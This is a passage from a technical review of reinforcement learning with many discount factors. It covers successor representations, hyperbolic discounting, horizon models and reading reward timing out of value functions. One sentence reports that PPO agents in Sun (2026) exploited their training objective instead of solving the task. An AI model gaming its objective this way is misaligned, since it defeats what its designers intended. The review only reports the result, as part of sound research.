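so an observer with the complete table at one discount can recover the one-step probabilities and calculate everything else from them. This is also much less sensitive to noise than inverting across discounts. If the errors in each row of M add up to no more than a small amount ε, those in each row of P add up to at most about 4ε at γ = 0.9. Predicting ten steps ahead with P raises the limit to about 40ε, whereas the errors in an inversion across discounts can grow far faster than that.

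Several discounts aren't necessary for an agent with a small table of states. They are useful when the observer can't get the whole table, or when the table is too large to invert. The observer can then estimate the arrival time at one target from just two entries at several discounts.

### Order and distance

In *Predicting the Future with Multi-scale Successor Representations*, Momennejad and Howard (2018) proposed that the brain might keep successor representations at several discounts for this reason. They showed that such a set is the Laplace transform of the sequence of future states, and they inverted the transform with the linear approximation from Shankar and Howard's model of memory. This gives a rough timeline for each possible target, which shows the order in which the agent will reach different states and how far away each one is.

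The distance counts steps along the agent's usual route, so two rooms that share a wall but no door can be far apart. Momennejad cites recordings from the human medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus, in which signals of distance to a goal also reflected path length rather than straight-line distance.

The proposal also predicts how single neurons should respond as an animal approaches a goal. In an ordinary successor representation, the goal's entry rises steadily during the approach. After inversion, different units should respond most strongly at different distances from the goal, so that they become active one after another. Momennejad and Howard pointed to cells with this kind of tuning in animals and people. The match is only qualitative, and a brain could produce cells tuned to distance without computing an inverse Laplace transform.

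Momennejad and Howard also suggested that the representations at different horizons might come from different policies, which would let an animal choose a policy to suit its planning horizon. That could help with planning, but it would invalidate the timeline, because the tables would describe different policies.

### Learning the timeline from memory

*Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time*, by Zoran Tiganj and colleagues, gets a similar timeline without TD learning. Their model keeps a blurred record of recent events and how long ago they happened. When a new event occurs, the model strengthens the link from each recorded event to the new one, separately for each time lag. If a bell tends to come 20 seconds before food, the link from bell to food grows stronger at a lag of about 20 seconds. When the bell rings again, the model uses that link to predict food in about 20 seconds.

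The model applies the inverse Laplace transform to its memory of the past before learning, then averages over many experiences, so it never has to invert learned values. It also needs no intermediate states and can directly link two events 17.4 seconds apart. The timeline still becomes less precise at longer delays, because the memory does too.

Tiganj and colleagues illustrate the use of a timeline with a cup of very hot coffee, which will burn the drinker's mouth now but taste good in a few minutes. A single value averages the burn and the good taste. With a timeline, a person can turn the coffee down if they are in a hurry and buy it if they have time to wait.

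The model's main drawback is that it links only events that occur in the same stretch of experience. Suppose an agent has seen A lead to B and, at other times, B lead to C, but has never seen all three together. TD learning can still link A to C because its estimate for A builds on its estimate for B, but the model's links in memory can't do this. Tiganj and colleagues acknowledge that their method may learn much more slowly than TD learning in tasks where the current state is enough to predict what comes next. The timeline also adds up all possible routes, so comparing specific sequences of actions still requires a separate model of the environment.

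They cite an experiment by Singh and Howard (2017) as evidence that people can consult such a timeline. Participants learned a probabilistic sequence of letters. The experimenters occasionally interrupted it to show two letters and ask which was likely to appear sooner. When participants answered correctly, their response time depended only on how far ahead the sooner letter was. When they were wrong, it depended on how far ahead the later letter was. This is expected if people search forwards from the present and stop at the first letter they find. Response times also rose less than proportionally with distance, which fits a compressed timeline. The experiment doesn't show how people learned the timeline, and inverting a set of successor representations could produce the same pattern.

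### Horizons in the human brain

As Momennejad describes, Brunec and Momennejad (2022) looked for several horizons in existing brain scans of people navigating a virtual Toronto. The participants had travelled realistic distances, some of them kilometres long, while being scanned. In one condition, they navigated from memory to a known goal. In the other, they followed a GPS arrow through an unfamiliar part of the city without knowing where it would lead.

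At each point on a route, Brunec and Momennejad compared the pattern of brain activity with a weighted sum of the patterns at later points on the same route. The weights fell with distance, as they do in a successor representation, and the researchers repeated the comparison with different discounts. They then asked which horizons fitted each region:

| Brain region | Approximate horizon |
|---|---|
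| Posterior hippocampus | 25 metres |
| Anterior hippocampus and orbitofrontal regions | 100 to 300 metres |
| Anterior prefrontal cortex | Up to 1 kilometre |

In the prefrontal cortex, the longest horizons appeared only when participants were navigating to a known goal. Shorter horizons, covering distances visible on the screen, also appeared when participants followed the GPS arrow.

These results fit the idea of a set of successor representations at different scales, but slowly changing brain activity could also explain them. Such activity will resemble later activity whether or not it predicts anything, so a region with slower activity would seem to have a longer horizon. The difference between the two conditions suggests that slow activity isn't the whole explanation. But the conditions also differed in how well participants knew the area, so the effect isn't necessarily due to planning.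 Even if different regions do have different horizons, the scans don't show that the brain combines them to work out when the person will arrive somewhere.

### When the route changes

The successor representation describes the routes the agent has been taking. Suppose someone locks the door between rooms B and C, so that B now leads straight to the exit. An agent that starts in B a few times will learn that B no longer leads to C. But its entry for C from room A will still be 0.81 at γ = 0.9, because it hasn't walked from A since the change. The readout from A will still show a visit to C in two steps.

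People make this kind of mistake. In experiments that Momennejad reviews, participants adjusted their plans better after changes in the rewards than after changes in the connections between states. A successor representation would produce the same asymmetry, since new rewards require only a new multiplication. People still solved both problems, but they took longer when the connections had changed. Momennejad argues that they update the representation by replaying past experience between decisions. In a brain-imaging study by Russek and colleagues (2021), participants made more errors when the activity pattern for a starting state still resembled the pattern for a state it no longer led to.

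A new policy can make the table out of date even if the environment stays the same. *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer* (2026) proposes building the representation from longer stretches of behaviour to reduce this problem, because the resulting features change less when the task changes. It is safer for an observer to let the agent retrace or replay the route before trusting an arrival time.

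### Sampling future states

A camera image or a robot's joint angles can take endlessly many values, so no table can list every target. In 2020 Michael Janner and colleagues introduced the γ-model, a neural network that generates examples of future states instead of storing a number for each one. AIhub's *The successor representation gamma models and infinite horizon prediction* (2021) gives the distribution of these states as

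μ(x | s, a) = (1 − γ) · [ p₁(x) + γ p₂(x) + γ² p₃(x) + … ]

where p_k(x) is the probability of being in state x, k steps after taking action a in state s. Apart from the factor 1 − γ, and the fact that the count starts at the next state, this is the successor representation. The factor makes the weights add up to 1. Drawing a sample is therefore like following the policy with a chance of 1 − γ of stopping at each step, then recording where the agent stops. Because the stopping times have a geometric distribution, researchers now usually call these networks geometric horizon models.

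The network learns like a TD learner. With probability 1 − γ, its training target is the real next state. Otherwise, the target is a state the network generates from that next state. At γ = 0.99, the network generates 99% of its training targets, so its mistakes can feed back into its training. *Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods struggled to predict accurately beyond 20 to 50 steps.

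Farebrother and colleagues use flow matching, in which a network learns to move a point of random noise, in many small steps, until it becomes a plausible state. A simple version would generate a complete future state and then train the network to reach it from unrelated noise. Their method instead follows the previous network's path part of the way and trains the new network to copy its direction there. This removes a source of randomness that does more harm at longer horizons. On a simulated maze task, they trained models with effective horizons of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. The new method stayed accurate at all of them, and at 100 steps its error in predicting value was almost 10,000 times smaller than the simple version's.

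But as Chung, Lee and Oh (2026) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, a sample from such a model doesn't indicate how many steps ahead the state lies. An observer could recover the timing by counting how often samples land in a target region at several discounts and inverting the results, but this would need a great many samples. If 10% of 2,048 samples land in the region, chance alone gives the count an error of about 7%, which inversion would then magnify.

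A region also complicates the formula for first arrival. The agent may enter at different points, and some may lead to longer stays than others, so M_γ(g, g) is no longer a single number. An agent can avoid this by learning E[γᵀ] directly for the region. After each step, it moves its estimate towards γ if it has just arrived, and otherwise towards γ times its estimate for the next state. If it learns these estimates at several discounts, it can invert the resulting bank in the usual way, but it must learn a new bank for each new target region.

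Chung and colleagues remove the ambiguity by giving the network the number of steps as an input. Their universal horizon model learns to predict the state one step ahead from real data, and the state n + 1 steps ahead from its own n-step prediction at the next state. An observer can then get the probability that the agent will be in a region after 20 steps without an inversion. Errors can still build up over the chain of predictions, and Chung and colleagues lengthen the horizon gradually during training and cap it. On 100 simulated tasks, an agent trained with the model had an average success rate 14% higher than that of the strongest alternative. This is evidence that the predictions are useful for learning, but it doesn't measure how accurate their timing is.

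### One model for many horizons

Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, train one network that takes both the policy and the discount as inputs. They also add a penalty that makes its predictions at different discounts agree with each other. It rests on the fact that one can build a long-horizon sample at discount γ from a shorter one at discount β. Take one real step, then do one of three things:

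- stop there, with probability 1 − γ
- jump ahead with a sample at β and stop, with probability γ(1 − γ)/(1 − β)
- jump ahead with a sample at β and continue from there with a sample at γ, with probability γ(γ − β)/(1 − β).

With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.9, these probabilities are 1%, 9.9% and 89.1%. The mean delay is 100 steps, as it should be. Without the intermediate jump, the model would have to build its long-horizon prediction from another long-horizon prediction that starts only one step later.

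Farebrother and colleagues tested the penalty at γ = 0.995, an effective horizon of 200 steps. In a giant maze with a simulated four-legged robot, it reduced the distance between predicted and real states by 28% for one set of policies, and fewer samples passed through walls. Planning improved by only 5% on average, because the planner used horizons of 50 to 100 steps, where the model was already accurate enough.

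Agreement between the values at different discounts matters more for reading arrival times than for planning, because inversion magnifies errors that vary from one discount to the next. The penalty can't remove errors that all the discounts share, such as wrongly treating a certain wall as passable for the robot.

*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar relation for models that learn from recorded behaviour. The model takes its short jumps from real states later in the same recording, and uses its own predictions only beyond that point. This gives it more real data to learn from. The predictions let it join parts of different recordings, so it can generate states that no single recording reached from the same starting point.

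Lawson and colleagues used these states as extra goals when training agents to imitate the recordings. Average success rose from 31% to 79% on navigation tasks that required combining familiar routes, and from 13% to 52% on manipulation tasks. This introduces some bias, because a recording ends after a limited time and follows only one of the policies that produced the data. An arrival time read from such a model would describe an agent that switches between those policies, and that agent may be faster or slower than any in the recordings.

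## What have agents trained on many horizons shown?

Researchers have mostly trained agents on many horizons to make them score higher or learn faster, not to find out when the agents expect reward. The best-known example is the hyperbolic agent of Fedus and colleagues, which combines its values in a weighted sum and never inverts them to recover when it expects reward.

### From an unknown risk to a hyperbolic discount

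An agent with one discount factor acts as if it knew that each step carries a risk of exactly 1−γ that everything stops. Following an argument Peter Sozou published in 1998, Fedus and colleagues consider an agent that knows the risk is constant but doesn't know how large it is.

They express the risk as a hazard rate λ = −ln γ, so the chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt), or γᵗ. Suppose the agent considers small hazards more likely than large ones, with probability density

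p(λ) = (1/k) e^(−λ/k)

The average hazard is k. Averaging the chance of survival over all possible hazards gives

∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1 / (1 + kt)

The hyperbolic discount flattens at long delays because surviving is evidence that the hazard is low. An agent that has survived t steps should lower its estimate of the hazard from k to k/(1 + kt). With k = 0.05, the estimate falls by half, to 0.025, after 20 steps.

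Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference. Fedus and colleagues describe a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million now, but if the choice were between day 365 and day 366, many would wait the extra day. A hyperbolic discount with k = 0.2 per day produces the same pattern. Waiting from today until tomorrow lowers a reward's weight by 17%, which outweighs the 10% gain, but waiting from day 365 to day 366 lowers it by only 0.3%. With a single γ, the extra day always lowers the weight by the same percentage.

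### A weighted sum in place of an inversion

Rewriting the average in terms of γ instead of λ gives

1 / (1 + kt) = ∫ w(γ) γᵗ dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1)

where γ runs from 0 to 1. A value is a sum of rewards weighted by γᵗ, so the same weights turn ordinary values into a hyperbolic one. With a finite number of discounts, Fedus and colleagues approximate the integral by a sum:

V_hyperbolic ≈ Σᵢ (γᵢ₊₁ − γᵢ) · w(γᵢ) · V(γᵢ)

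At k = 1, the weight w is 1 at every discount, which gives the plain average that produced the hyperbolic choices of Kurth-Nelson and Redish's small learners. For room A of the corridor, the average of 2 + 10γ² over all discounts is 2 + 10/3, or 5.33. Multiplying the reward of 10 by the hyperbolic discount 1/(1 + 2) and adding the 2 gives the same answer. At k = 0.05, the weight is 20γ¹⁹, which strongly favours long horizons. About 64% of the total weight lies above γ = 0.95 and 18% above 0.99.

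This calculation is much less sensitive to noise than an inversion. The weights are all positive and add up to about 1, so if every value is off by at most 0.01, the result is off by at most about 0.01. The inversion by hand used weights such as 35 and −20, which can magnify errors. But the result is a single number, so like an ordinary value, it doesn't show when the agent expects reward.

A network can also learn the conversion from examples. Masset and colleagues trained their decoder to output the value of a reward under the discount 1/(1 + 0.9t), using only the learned values of the first state on their simulated track. The decoder was reliable when those values came from several discount factors, but not when they came from only one.

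### Pathworld

Fedus and colleagues tested the weighted sum in a small task called Pathworld. The agent chooses one of several paths and follows it until it reaches the end or dies. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i, so the danger grows faster than the reward. In each episode the simulation draws a new hazard from the exponential distribution with k = 0.05 and hides it from the agent.

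The true value of path i is therefore i/(1 + 0.05i²). Paths 4 and 5 are the best, at 2.22 each. These are the errors of agents with different discounts:

| Discount | Mean squared error over the paths |
|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.002 |
| γ = 0.99 | 2.288 |
| γ = 0.975 | 0.566 |
| γ = 0.95 | 1.461 |
| γ = 0.9 | 2.253 |
| γ = 0.75 | 2.809 |

The agent with γ = 0.975 chooses a best path, number 4, but it undervalues the long paths. It estimates path 10 at 0.80, when the true value is 1.67. Between paths 1 and 10, it would take path 1, which is worth only 0.95.

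The hyperbolic agent has an advantage because its assumption about the hazard is exactly right. When Fedus and colleagues gave it the wrong k, its error rose to 0.493 for twice the true value and 0.814 for half, about as large as the error of the best single discount. When they drew the hazard from a uniform distribution with the same mean, its error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975. The agent also needs very long horizons. With no discount above 0.99, its error rose from 0.002 to 0.233, because the sum then leaves out the 18% of the weight that falls on those discounts.

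### Where the Atari gains came from

In the same paper, Fedus and colleagues then turned to Atari video games. They started with Rainbow, a strong agent that combines several improvements to deep Q-learning, gave it heads at ten discounts, and had it choose actions by their hyperbolic sum. The new agent beat Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games.

Unlike Rainbow, this agent both learns at many horizons and acts hyperbolically. To separate the effects of these two changes, Fedus and colleagues trained Multi-Rainbow, which learns at all ten discounts but acts on the values for just one. It did about as well as the hyperbolic agent, so the gain came from learning at many horizons, not from acting hyperbolically.

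Researchers call such extra predictions auxiliary tasks. All the heads share most of the network, so learning to predict reward at several horizons can improve the internal description that the acting head uses. Hyperbolic discounting also offered little benefit in these games, where the main risk is that the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action.

The benefit varies a lot between games. In the published scores for 60 games, Multi-Rainbow scores higher than Rainbow in 39, lower in 18 and the same in 3. It scores 65,000 in Seaquest, where Rainbow scores 12,000, but only 900 in Private Eye, where Rainbow scores 22,000. With only three runs per game, some of these differences may be chance. The extra heads also worked poorly with prioritised replay, in which an agent trains more often on experiences with large TD errors. Multi-Rainbow averaged the errors over all its heads, and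 preliminary runs that used only the error at the longest horizon looked better.

### Keeping track of elapsed time

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) points out a flaw in the hyperbolic agent. The agent's policy depends only on the current state, but under hyperbolic discounting the best action also depends on how much time has passed.

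For example, suppose that after ten steps an agent can take a reward of 10 immediately or a reward of 15 three steps later. With k = 1, the two are worth 10/11 = 0.91 and 15/14 = 1.07 at the start, so the better plan is to wait. When the agent of Fedus and colleagues reaches this choice, it counts delays from zero again, which ignores the evidence of safety from surviving ten steps. The rewards are now worth 10 and 15/4 = 3.75, so it takes the 10.

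Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, correct this by changing the weights as time passes. If wᵢ is the weight on discount γᵢ at the start, the weight after t steps is

wᵢ γᵢᵗ / Σⱼ wⱼ γⱼᵗ

Following Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the initial probability of each hazard by the chance of surviving t steps under it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Long horizons gain weight as the episode goes on. At the fork, the later reward is now worth 15 × 11/14 = 11.8, so the agent keeps to its plan.

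The corrected agent did better than the uncorrected one on 39 of the 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18%. It still did considerably better than a version that also received the time as an input but reset its discounting at every step. Both agents in the main comparison discount hyperbolically, so the result shows the benefit of consistent planning, not that hyperbolic discounting beats a well-chosen single discount.

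Schultheis and colleagues also describe how to estimate a discount function from recorded decisions. The estimate could show how patient a person or agent is, but not when they expect a reward.

### Differences between neighbouring values

A simpler combination of values does carry some timing. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, split a long-horizon value into the value at the shortest horizon plus a series of differences between neighbouring discounts. They call their method TD(Δ). For discounts γ₁ < γ₂, the difference is

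W = V(γ₂) − V(γ₁)

A reward at delay t has weight γ₂ᵗ − γ₁ᵗ in this difference. The weight is zero for an immediate reward, which counts fully in both values, and close to zero for a very distant one, which counts for little in either. In between is a band of delays that the difference mostly measures:

| Delay | Weight in V(0.9) − V(0.5) | Weight in V(0.99) − V(0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
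| 1 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 100 | less than 0.001 | 0.37 |

The first band peaks at a delay of 3 steps and the second at 25. The bands are wide and overlap, but they can separate the reward of 1 after 2 steps from the reward of 2.32 after 10, which have the same discounted value at γ = 0.9. The nearer reward contributes 0.56 to the first band and 0.17 to the second, while the farther one contributes 0.81 to the first and 1.29 to the second.

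Computing a band is a small step towards inversion. It subtracts neighbouring values, as the inversion by hand did, but doesn't divide by the gap between discounts or repeat the procedure. A single subtraction hardly magnifies errors. If each value is off by at most 0.01, the band is off by at most 0.02. But the observer learns only roughly when the reward will come, and a large band could mean either a large reward or one that comes close to the band's peak.

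Romoff and colleagues learn the bands directly. In the TD equations for two discounts, the immediate reward is the same, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

W(s) = E[ (γ₂ − γ₁) V₁(s′) + γ₂ W(s′) ]

Here V₁ is the value at γ₁ and s′ is the next state. The shorter-horizon value at the next state replaces the reward. In the corridor with discounts 0.5 and 0.9, room B has values 5 and 9, so its band is 4. The band for room A is then 0.4 × 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, which matches the difference between its two values, 10.1 − 4.5.

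The split is meant to speed up learning. Short-horizon parts can use larger step sizes and settle early, and longer-horizon parts then build on them. Romoff and colleagues prove that, when values are weighted sums of fixed features, the parts always add up to what ordinary TD learning would produce if every part has matching learning settings and the starting guesses agree. The benefit comes from adjusting the settings for each horizon. They report gains in a small ring-shaped task and in Atari games with frequent rewards. They did not use the parts to read when rewards would come.

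### The myopic learning bias

Short horizons can be more accurate than long ones, even for predicting long-term reward. Masset and colleagues call this the myopic learning bias. When an agent has limited experience, short-horizon values are more accurate if the near future is more certain than the distant future, and long-horizon values are more accurate if the reverse is true.

One illustration is a maze with two forks. Nearly every state gives a random reward between −0.5 and 0.5, but each fork has one branch that leads to a certain reward of 1. This reward is far from the first fork and close to the second. The agent learns from only three walks, so the random rewards don't average out. At the first fork, a short-horizon agent discounts the distant reward so heavily that it chooses almost at random. At the second, a long-horizon agent adds up all the random rewards that follow, which can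 obscure the certain one. Agents with one discount chose correctly 77% of the time at γ = 0.6 and 83% at γ = 0.99. An agent that learned values at both discounts, and used a trained network to choose actions from them, chose correctly 94% of the time.

Masset and colleagues found the same pattern in a deep network that plays Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent must land a spacecraft by firing one of three engines, or none, at each step. The agent chooses actions by its values at γ = 0.99 and also learns values at 25 extra discounts, evenly spaced from 0.6 to 0.99. After training, they measured the return at γ = 0.99 that the agent went on to collect from 25,000 states, then checked how well the values at each discount ranked those states.

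On average over ten networks, short-horizon values gave the more accurate ranking close to the landing site, even though the test compared them with the long-horizon return, while long-horizon values were more accurate far from the site. The test measured the accuracy of the values, not whether the extra discounts improved the landings.

The bias fades with experience. In a simulation where an agent moved at random on a grid, its value estimates were more accurate at γ = 0.6 than at γ = 0.99 after two walks that started near the important rewards. With more walks, the estimates at γ = 0.99 approached the true values across the whole grid.

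To benefit from the bias, an agent must identify which part of its future is uncertain. The bank can help by showing how far away a large reward is, as it could in the maze with two forks. In other tasks the agent may need a separate measure of uncertainty, such as a count of the paths it hasn't tried.

### Choosing a horizon for each state

Two methods from 2026 let an agent change the weights on its horizons from one state to the next. Samiei and colleagues weight ten tables of values with a small network, called a gate, which they train to reduce the undiscounted TD error of the combined value.

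The best horizon depended on the task. An agent collecting scattered items did best with horizons of 16 to 32 steps, and longer horizons in this range worked better when the items were farther apart. In a task with four rooms and a large reward that disappeared after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps.

The gated agent then learned three such tasks in sequence and collected between 36 and 40 points in each, about as many as with the best single discount. The gate was less successful at finding that discount. In the four-room task, it settled on a good discount in four runs but favoured worse ones in five. The agent still reached the large reward in every run, sometimes with a discount at which an ordinary agent failed. Samiei and colleagues also reset the exploration rate and step size at every switch, so the agent didn't have to detect the change of task unaided.

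*Q(γ_H)*, by Albelaihi and Altahhan, uses a fixed rule instead of a trained gate to favour long horizons wherever one action clearly stands out. In the simpler version, the agent has five discounts from 0.7 to 0.99 and learns values as weighted sums of fixed features. On MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, it averaged 204 steps per episode. The best agent with one discount averaged 217, even though Albelaihi and Altahhan picked its discount after seeing the results. The improvement was 2% on Acrobot, a swinging robot arm, and little or none on most of the other six tasks.

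They also gave all five discounts equal weight on MountainCar, and this agent needed 217 steps too. So the gain there came from choosing horizons well, whereas in the Atari games of Fedus and colleagues it came from learning them. This is probably because the features in this version are fixed, so extra heads can't improve them as they can in a shared deep network. A deep version of *Q(γ_H)* improved on a standard deep agent by 7% on MountainCar. One weakness is that multiplying all the rewards by a constant changes how confident the agent appears, and therefore which horizons it uses.

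Mixing horizons can also make an agent perform worse. Sun (2026) used PPO, a common method that adjusts the policy directly, to train agents on tasks with delayed rewards. When the same training signal could also adjust the weights on different horizons, the agent learned to exploit the training objective instead of solving the task. Weighting the horizons by their uncertainty avoided this but made the agent permanently short-sighted.

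### Scores and reward times

Among these studies, only the small simulations by Masset and colleagues recovered reward times, using a decoder trained on tracks where those times were known. The Atari agents, *Q(γ_H)* and the gated agent of Samiei and colleagues improved or matched scores, and the Lunar Lander test measured the accuracy of values. A gate's weights don't reveal reward times either. A weight on a horizon of 16 steps means this horizon was useful for choosing actions, not that a reward is 16 steps away.

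Some of these agents' discounts would also make them poor candidates for an inversion. The 25 extra discounts in the Lunar Lander network are evenly spaced in γ, so only three have horizons longer than 20 steps, at about 24, 38 and 100. In the Atari agent of Fedus and colleagues, the largest discount was 0.99, and the formula that sets it suggests that nearly all the others were above 0.96. Their horizons would then run from about 33 to 100 steps. That range is varied enough to help a network learn, but it would make a reward at step 2 hard to distinguish from one at step 5.

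## Can a value network be trusted at a discount it was not trained on?

If an agent has learned values only for long horizons, a value at γ = 0.5 would help a great deal in working out when it expects early rewards. A discount-conditioned network takes γ as an input, so it can output a value at 0.5. But it outputs a number for every γ, whether or not anything in its training determined that number.

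### Inside a Γ-net

The main test of this idea is the Γ-net of Sherstan and colleagues, which learns from TD errors at several discounts at once. Its designer has to choose how to encode γ as an input, which discounts to sample at each step, and how to weight each error.

If the network receives only γ as input, long horizons are hard to distinguish. For example, discounts of 0.98 and 0.99 are almost equal, but their horizons are 50 and 100 steps. If it receives only the horizon, short horizons are hard to distinguish, because all the discounts from 0 to 0.5 fall between 1 and 2 on a scale that runs to 100. Sherstan and colleagues therefore give the network both γ and the horizon.

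The way the training discounts are drawn affects which horizons the network sees most. If the draws are uniform in γ from 0 to 0.99, about 91% of them have horizons below 10 steps. If they are uniform in the horizon from 1 to 100 steps, about 91% have horizons above 10. Sherstan and colleagues usually draw some discounts on each scale and always add the two ends of the range.

Finally, they multiply each TD error by 1−γ. With a reward of 1 at every step, the value is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so a 5% error is 0.5 in the first case and 5 in the second. Squaring makes the second error count 100 times as much. After scaling, both errors are 0.05.

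### The square wave, the robot arm and Atari

Sherstan and colleagues first used a signal that switches between 1 and −1 and repeats every 100 steps. They trained a linear learner on it for 50,000 steps, with six discounts per step, and the learner predicted it well at every horizon tested. Over 100 runs of each variant, giving the learner both γ and the horizon produced the lowest errors throughout. Scaling the errors improved predictions at short horizons but worsened them at long ones.

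In the next test, a person used a joystick to guide a robot arm around a wire maze, about fifty circuits in twelve minutes. The Γ-net predicted the speed of the shoulder joint, training on 32 discounts at every step. For comparison, Sherstan and colleagues trained a separate learner at each of four fixed discounts and added up the absolute errors over the whole recording:

| γ | Horizon (steps) | Γ-net error | Fixed-discount error |
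|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1025 | 1124 |
| 0.967 | 30 | 602 | 822 |
| 0.983 | 60 | 379 | 440 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 273 | 253 |

The Γ-net was 9% to 27% more accurate at the first three discounts and 8% less accurate at the longest. Both learners had already trained on this recording, so the errors don't show how either would do on new movements.

For the Atari test, Sherstan and colleagues trained an agent to play Centipede, froze it and recorded the activity of its last shared layer during play. They then trained the Γ-net to predict reward from those recordings. Its predictions therefore show what can be predicted from the activity, which may not be what the agent itself expects. To get accurate returns for comparison, they restored the game at 269 saved moments, played it to the end 1,000 times from each and averaged the results. They ran 2,000 rollouts from every state of one episode,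 which they plotted step by step.

They judged the network only slightly less accurate than networks trained at one discount each. Accuracy fell most when the network received only γ to describe the horizon, and drawing discounts only from the γ scale reduced accuracy most at long horizons. Scaling the errors helped in Centipede, but across the other games it tended to improve accuracy at short horizons and reduce it at medium and long ones.

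A low error could also be misleading. Some versions of the network reached the lowest squared error by predicting nearly the average return in every state. Sherstan and colleagues therefore considered only versions whose predictions rose and fell with the true returns. An observer who inverted the output of a network that gave the same predictions in every state would find the same reward profile everywhere.

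These comparisons don't test any discount that was left out of training. The Atari draws included every whole-number horizon from 1 to 100, and the nine test horizons were all whole numbers in that range. The results show only that one network can cover a range of discounts it has trained on.

### Between trained discounts

Sherstan and colleagues also tested untrained discounts, but with the fixed-horizon networks rather than the Γ-net. They took the networks trained at nine fixed horizons and estimated values at eight horizons in between, from 1.5 to 90 steps, by interpolating linearly between the outputs of the two nearest networks. These estimates were better than the Γ-net's, which they suspect is because the fixed networks were more accurate to begin with.

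Interpolation should work when rewards are never negative, because value then never falls as γ rises, so a value between two trained discounts must lie between the two trained values. The remaining error comes from the curvature between those points. For a reward of 1 after 10 steps, the values at horizons of 10 and 20 steps are 0.349 and 0.599. At a horizon of 15 steps, the true value is 0.502. Linear interpolation in γ gives 0.515, and linear interpolation in the horizon gives 0.474.

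Interpolation is less accurate when the trained discounts are further apart. *Short-to-Long* (2026) trains four separate learners with horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps, each feeding its internal activity to the next longer one. For a reward of 1 after 50 steps, interpolating in γ between the last two gives 0.472 at a horizon of 60, where the true value is 0.432. The agents in *Q(γ_H)* and in Samiei and colleagues' paper also learn only at fixed discounts, so an observer would have to interpolate for them too. The guarantee no longer holds when there are losses. In Samiei and colleagues' fork with a gain and then a loss of 50, the right branch is worth 10 at two discounts and peaks at 12.5 between them, but a straight line between those two discounts gives 10 throughout.

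Interpolated values don't help the observer read reward times, even when they are accurate. Each is a weighted sum of two values the observer already has, so it adds no information, and the decoder also has to handle its error.

### Beyond the trained range

A reward of 1,000 after 100 steps adds 0.03 to the value at γ = 0.9 and 366 to the value at γ = 0.99. Suppose a network has trained only at discounts up to 0.9 and its outputs are accurate to within 0.05. The same outputs would fit its training data whether or not that reward exists, so its output at γ = 0.99 depends on how it extrapolates.

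If rewards are bounded, exact values over any short range of discounts determine the values at every other discount. Values with errors mostly give only loose limits. If rewards are never negative, the value curve bends upwards, so extending the straight line through two known values gives a minimum for the value at a higher discount. In this example, the line through the values at 0.5 and 0.9 reaches 0.033 at γ = 0.99, which is correct as a minimum but too low to be useful, since the actual value is 366.

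A theorem in *AdaGamma* (2026) supplies a maximum distance between the two values. It covers discounts that vary with the state and agents that earn a bonus for acting unpredictably. With constant discounts and no bonus, it reduces to a simple rule:

|V(γ₂) − V(γ₁)| ≤ R · (H₂ − H₁)

Here R is the largest possible reward and H₁ and H₂ are the two effective horizons. With rewards of at most 1, a value can change by at most 10 when the horizon goes from 10 steps to 20, and by at most 100 when it goes from 100 to 200. The same limit applies to a discount between two trained ones, but there the second trained value narrows the possible range further.

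### An exact series between two discounts

Values at different discounts are nevertheless connected exactly, as Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, show. Write V_γ for the list of all states' values at discount γ, and P for the matrix of one-step probabilities. At a higher discount γ′, the values satisfy

V_γ′ = r + γ′ P V_γ′ = r + γ P V_γ′ + (γ′ − γ) P V_γ′

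This looks like the equation for a value at the lower discount γ, with the last term as an extra reward at every step. The successor representation M_γ adds up rewards at discount γ, so

V_γ′ = V_γ + (γ′ − γ) M_γ P V_γ′

The unknown values still appear on the right. Substituting the whole right-hand side for them, again and again, gives

V_γ′ = V_γ + D V_γ + D² V_γ + D³ V_γ + …, with D = (γ′ − γ) M_γ P

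In the corridor, rooms A, B and C have values 4.5, 5 and 10 at γ = 0.5. The value of A at γ′ = 0.9 is a sum whose first term is 4.5. The second term is 0.4 × (5 + 0.5 × 10) = 4, which uses the values of the two rooms ahead. The second terms for B and C, calculated the same way, are 4 and 0, so the third term for A is 0.4 × (4 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.6. All later terms are zero because the corridor ends, and the sum is 10.1, the correct value.

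The series converges whenever γ < γ′ < 1. It also works at γ′ = 1 if every episode ends. If one stops after the term with Dᴷ, and rewards lie between 0 and R, the error is at most

((γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ))ᴷ⁺¹ · R/(1 − γ′)

The fraction in the first bracket equals 1 − H/H′, where H and H′ are the two horizons. If the horizon doubles, each added term therefore halves the limit, and seven terms bring it below 1% of the largest possible value. A tenfold increase needs 44 terms for the same guarantee.

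The series can work even for the distant reward of 1,000. When it converts values from γ = 0.9 to 0.99, the terms up to D⁹ recover 57% of the value of 366, and those up to D¹⁴ recover 96%. The value of the starting state alone gave almost no clue to this reward, but the series also uses the values of later states, which are large close to the reward even at γ = 0.9.

So besides one state's bank, the observer needs accurate values for the states the agent will pass through, and either P or recorded trajectories under the same policy. Tang and colleagues tested the series on a random ten-state task, going from γ = 0.2 to 0.8. With exact calculations, the error shrank steadily as they added terms. With ten sampled trajectories, it fell at first and then rose slightly. The best number of terms was lower when the starting values were noisier.

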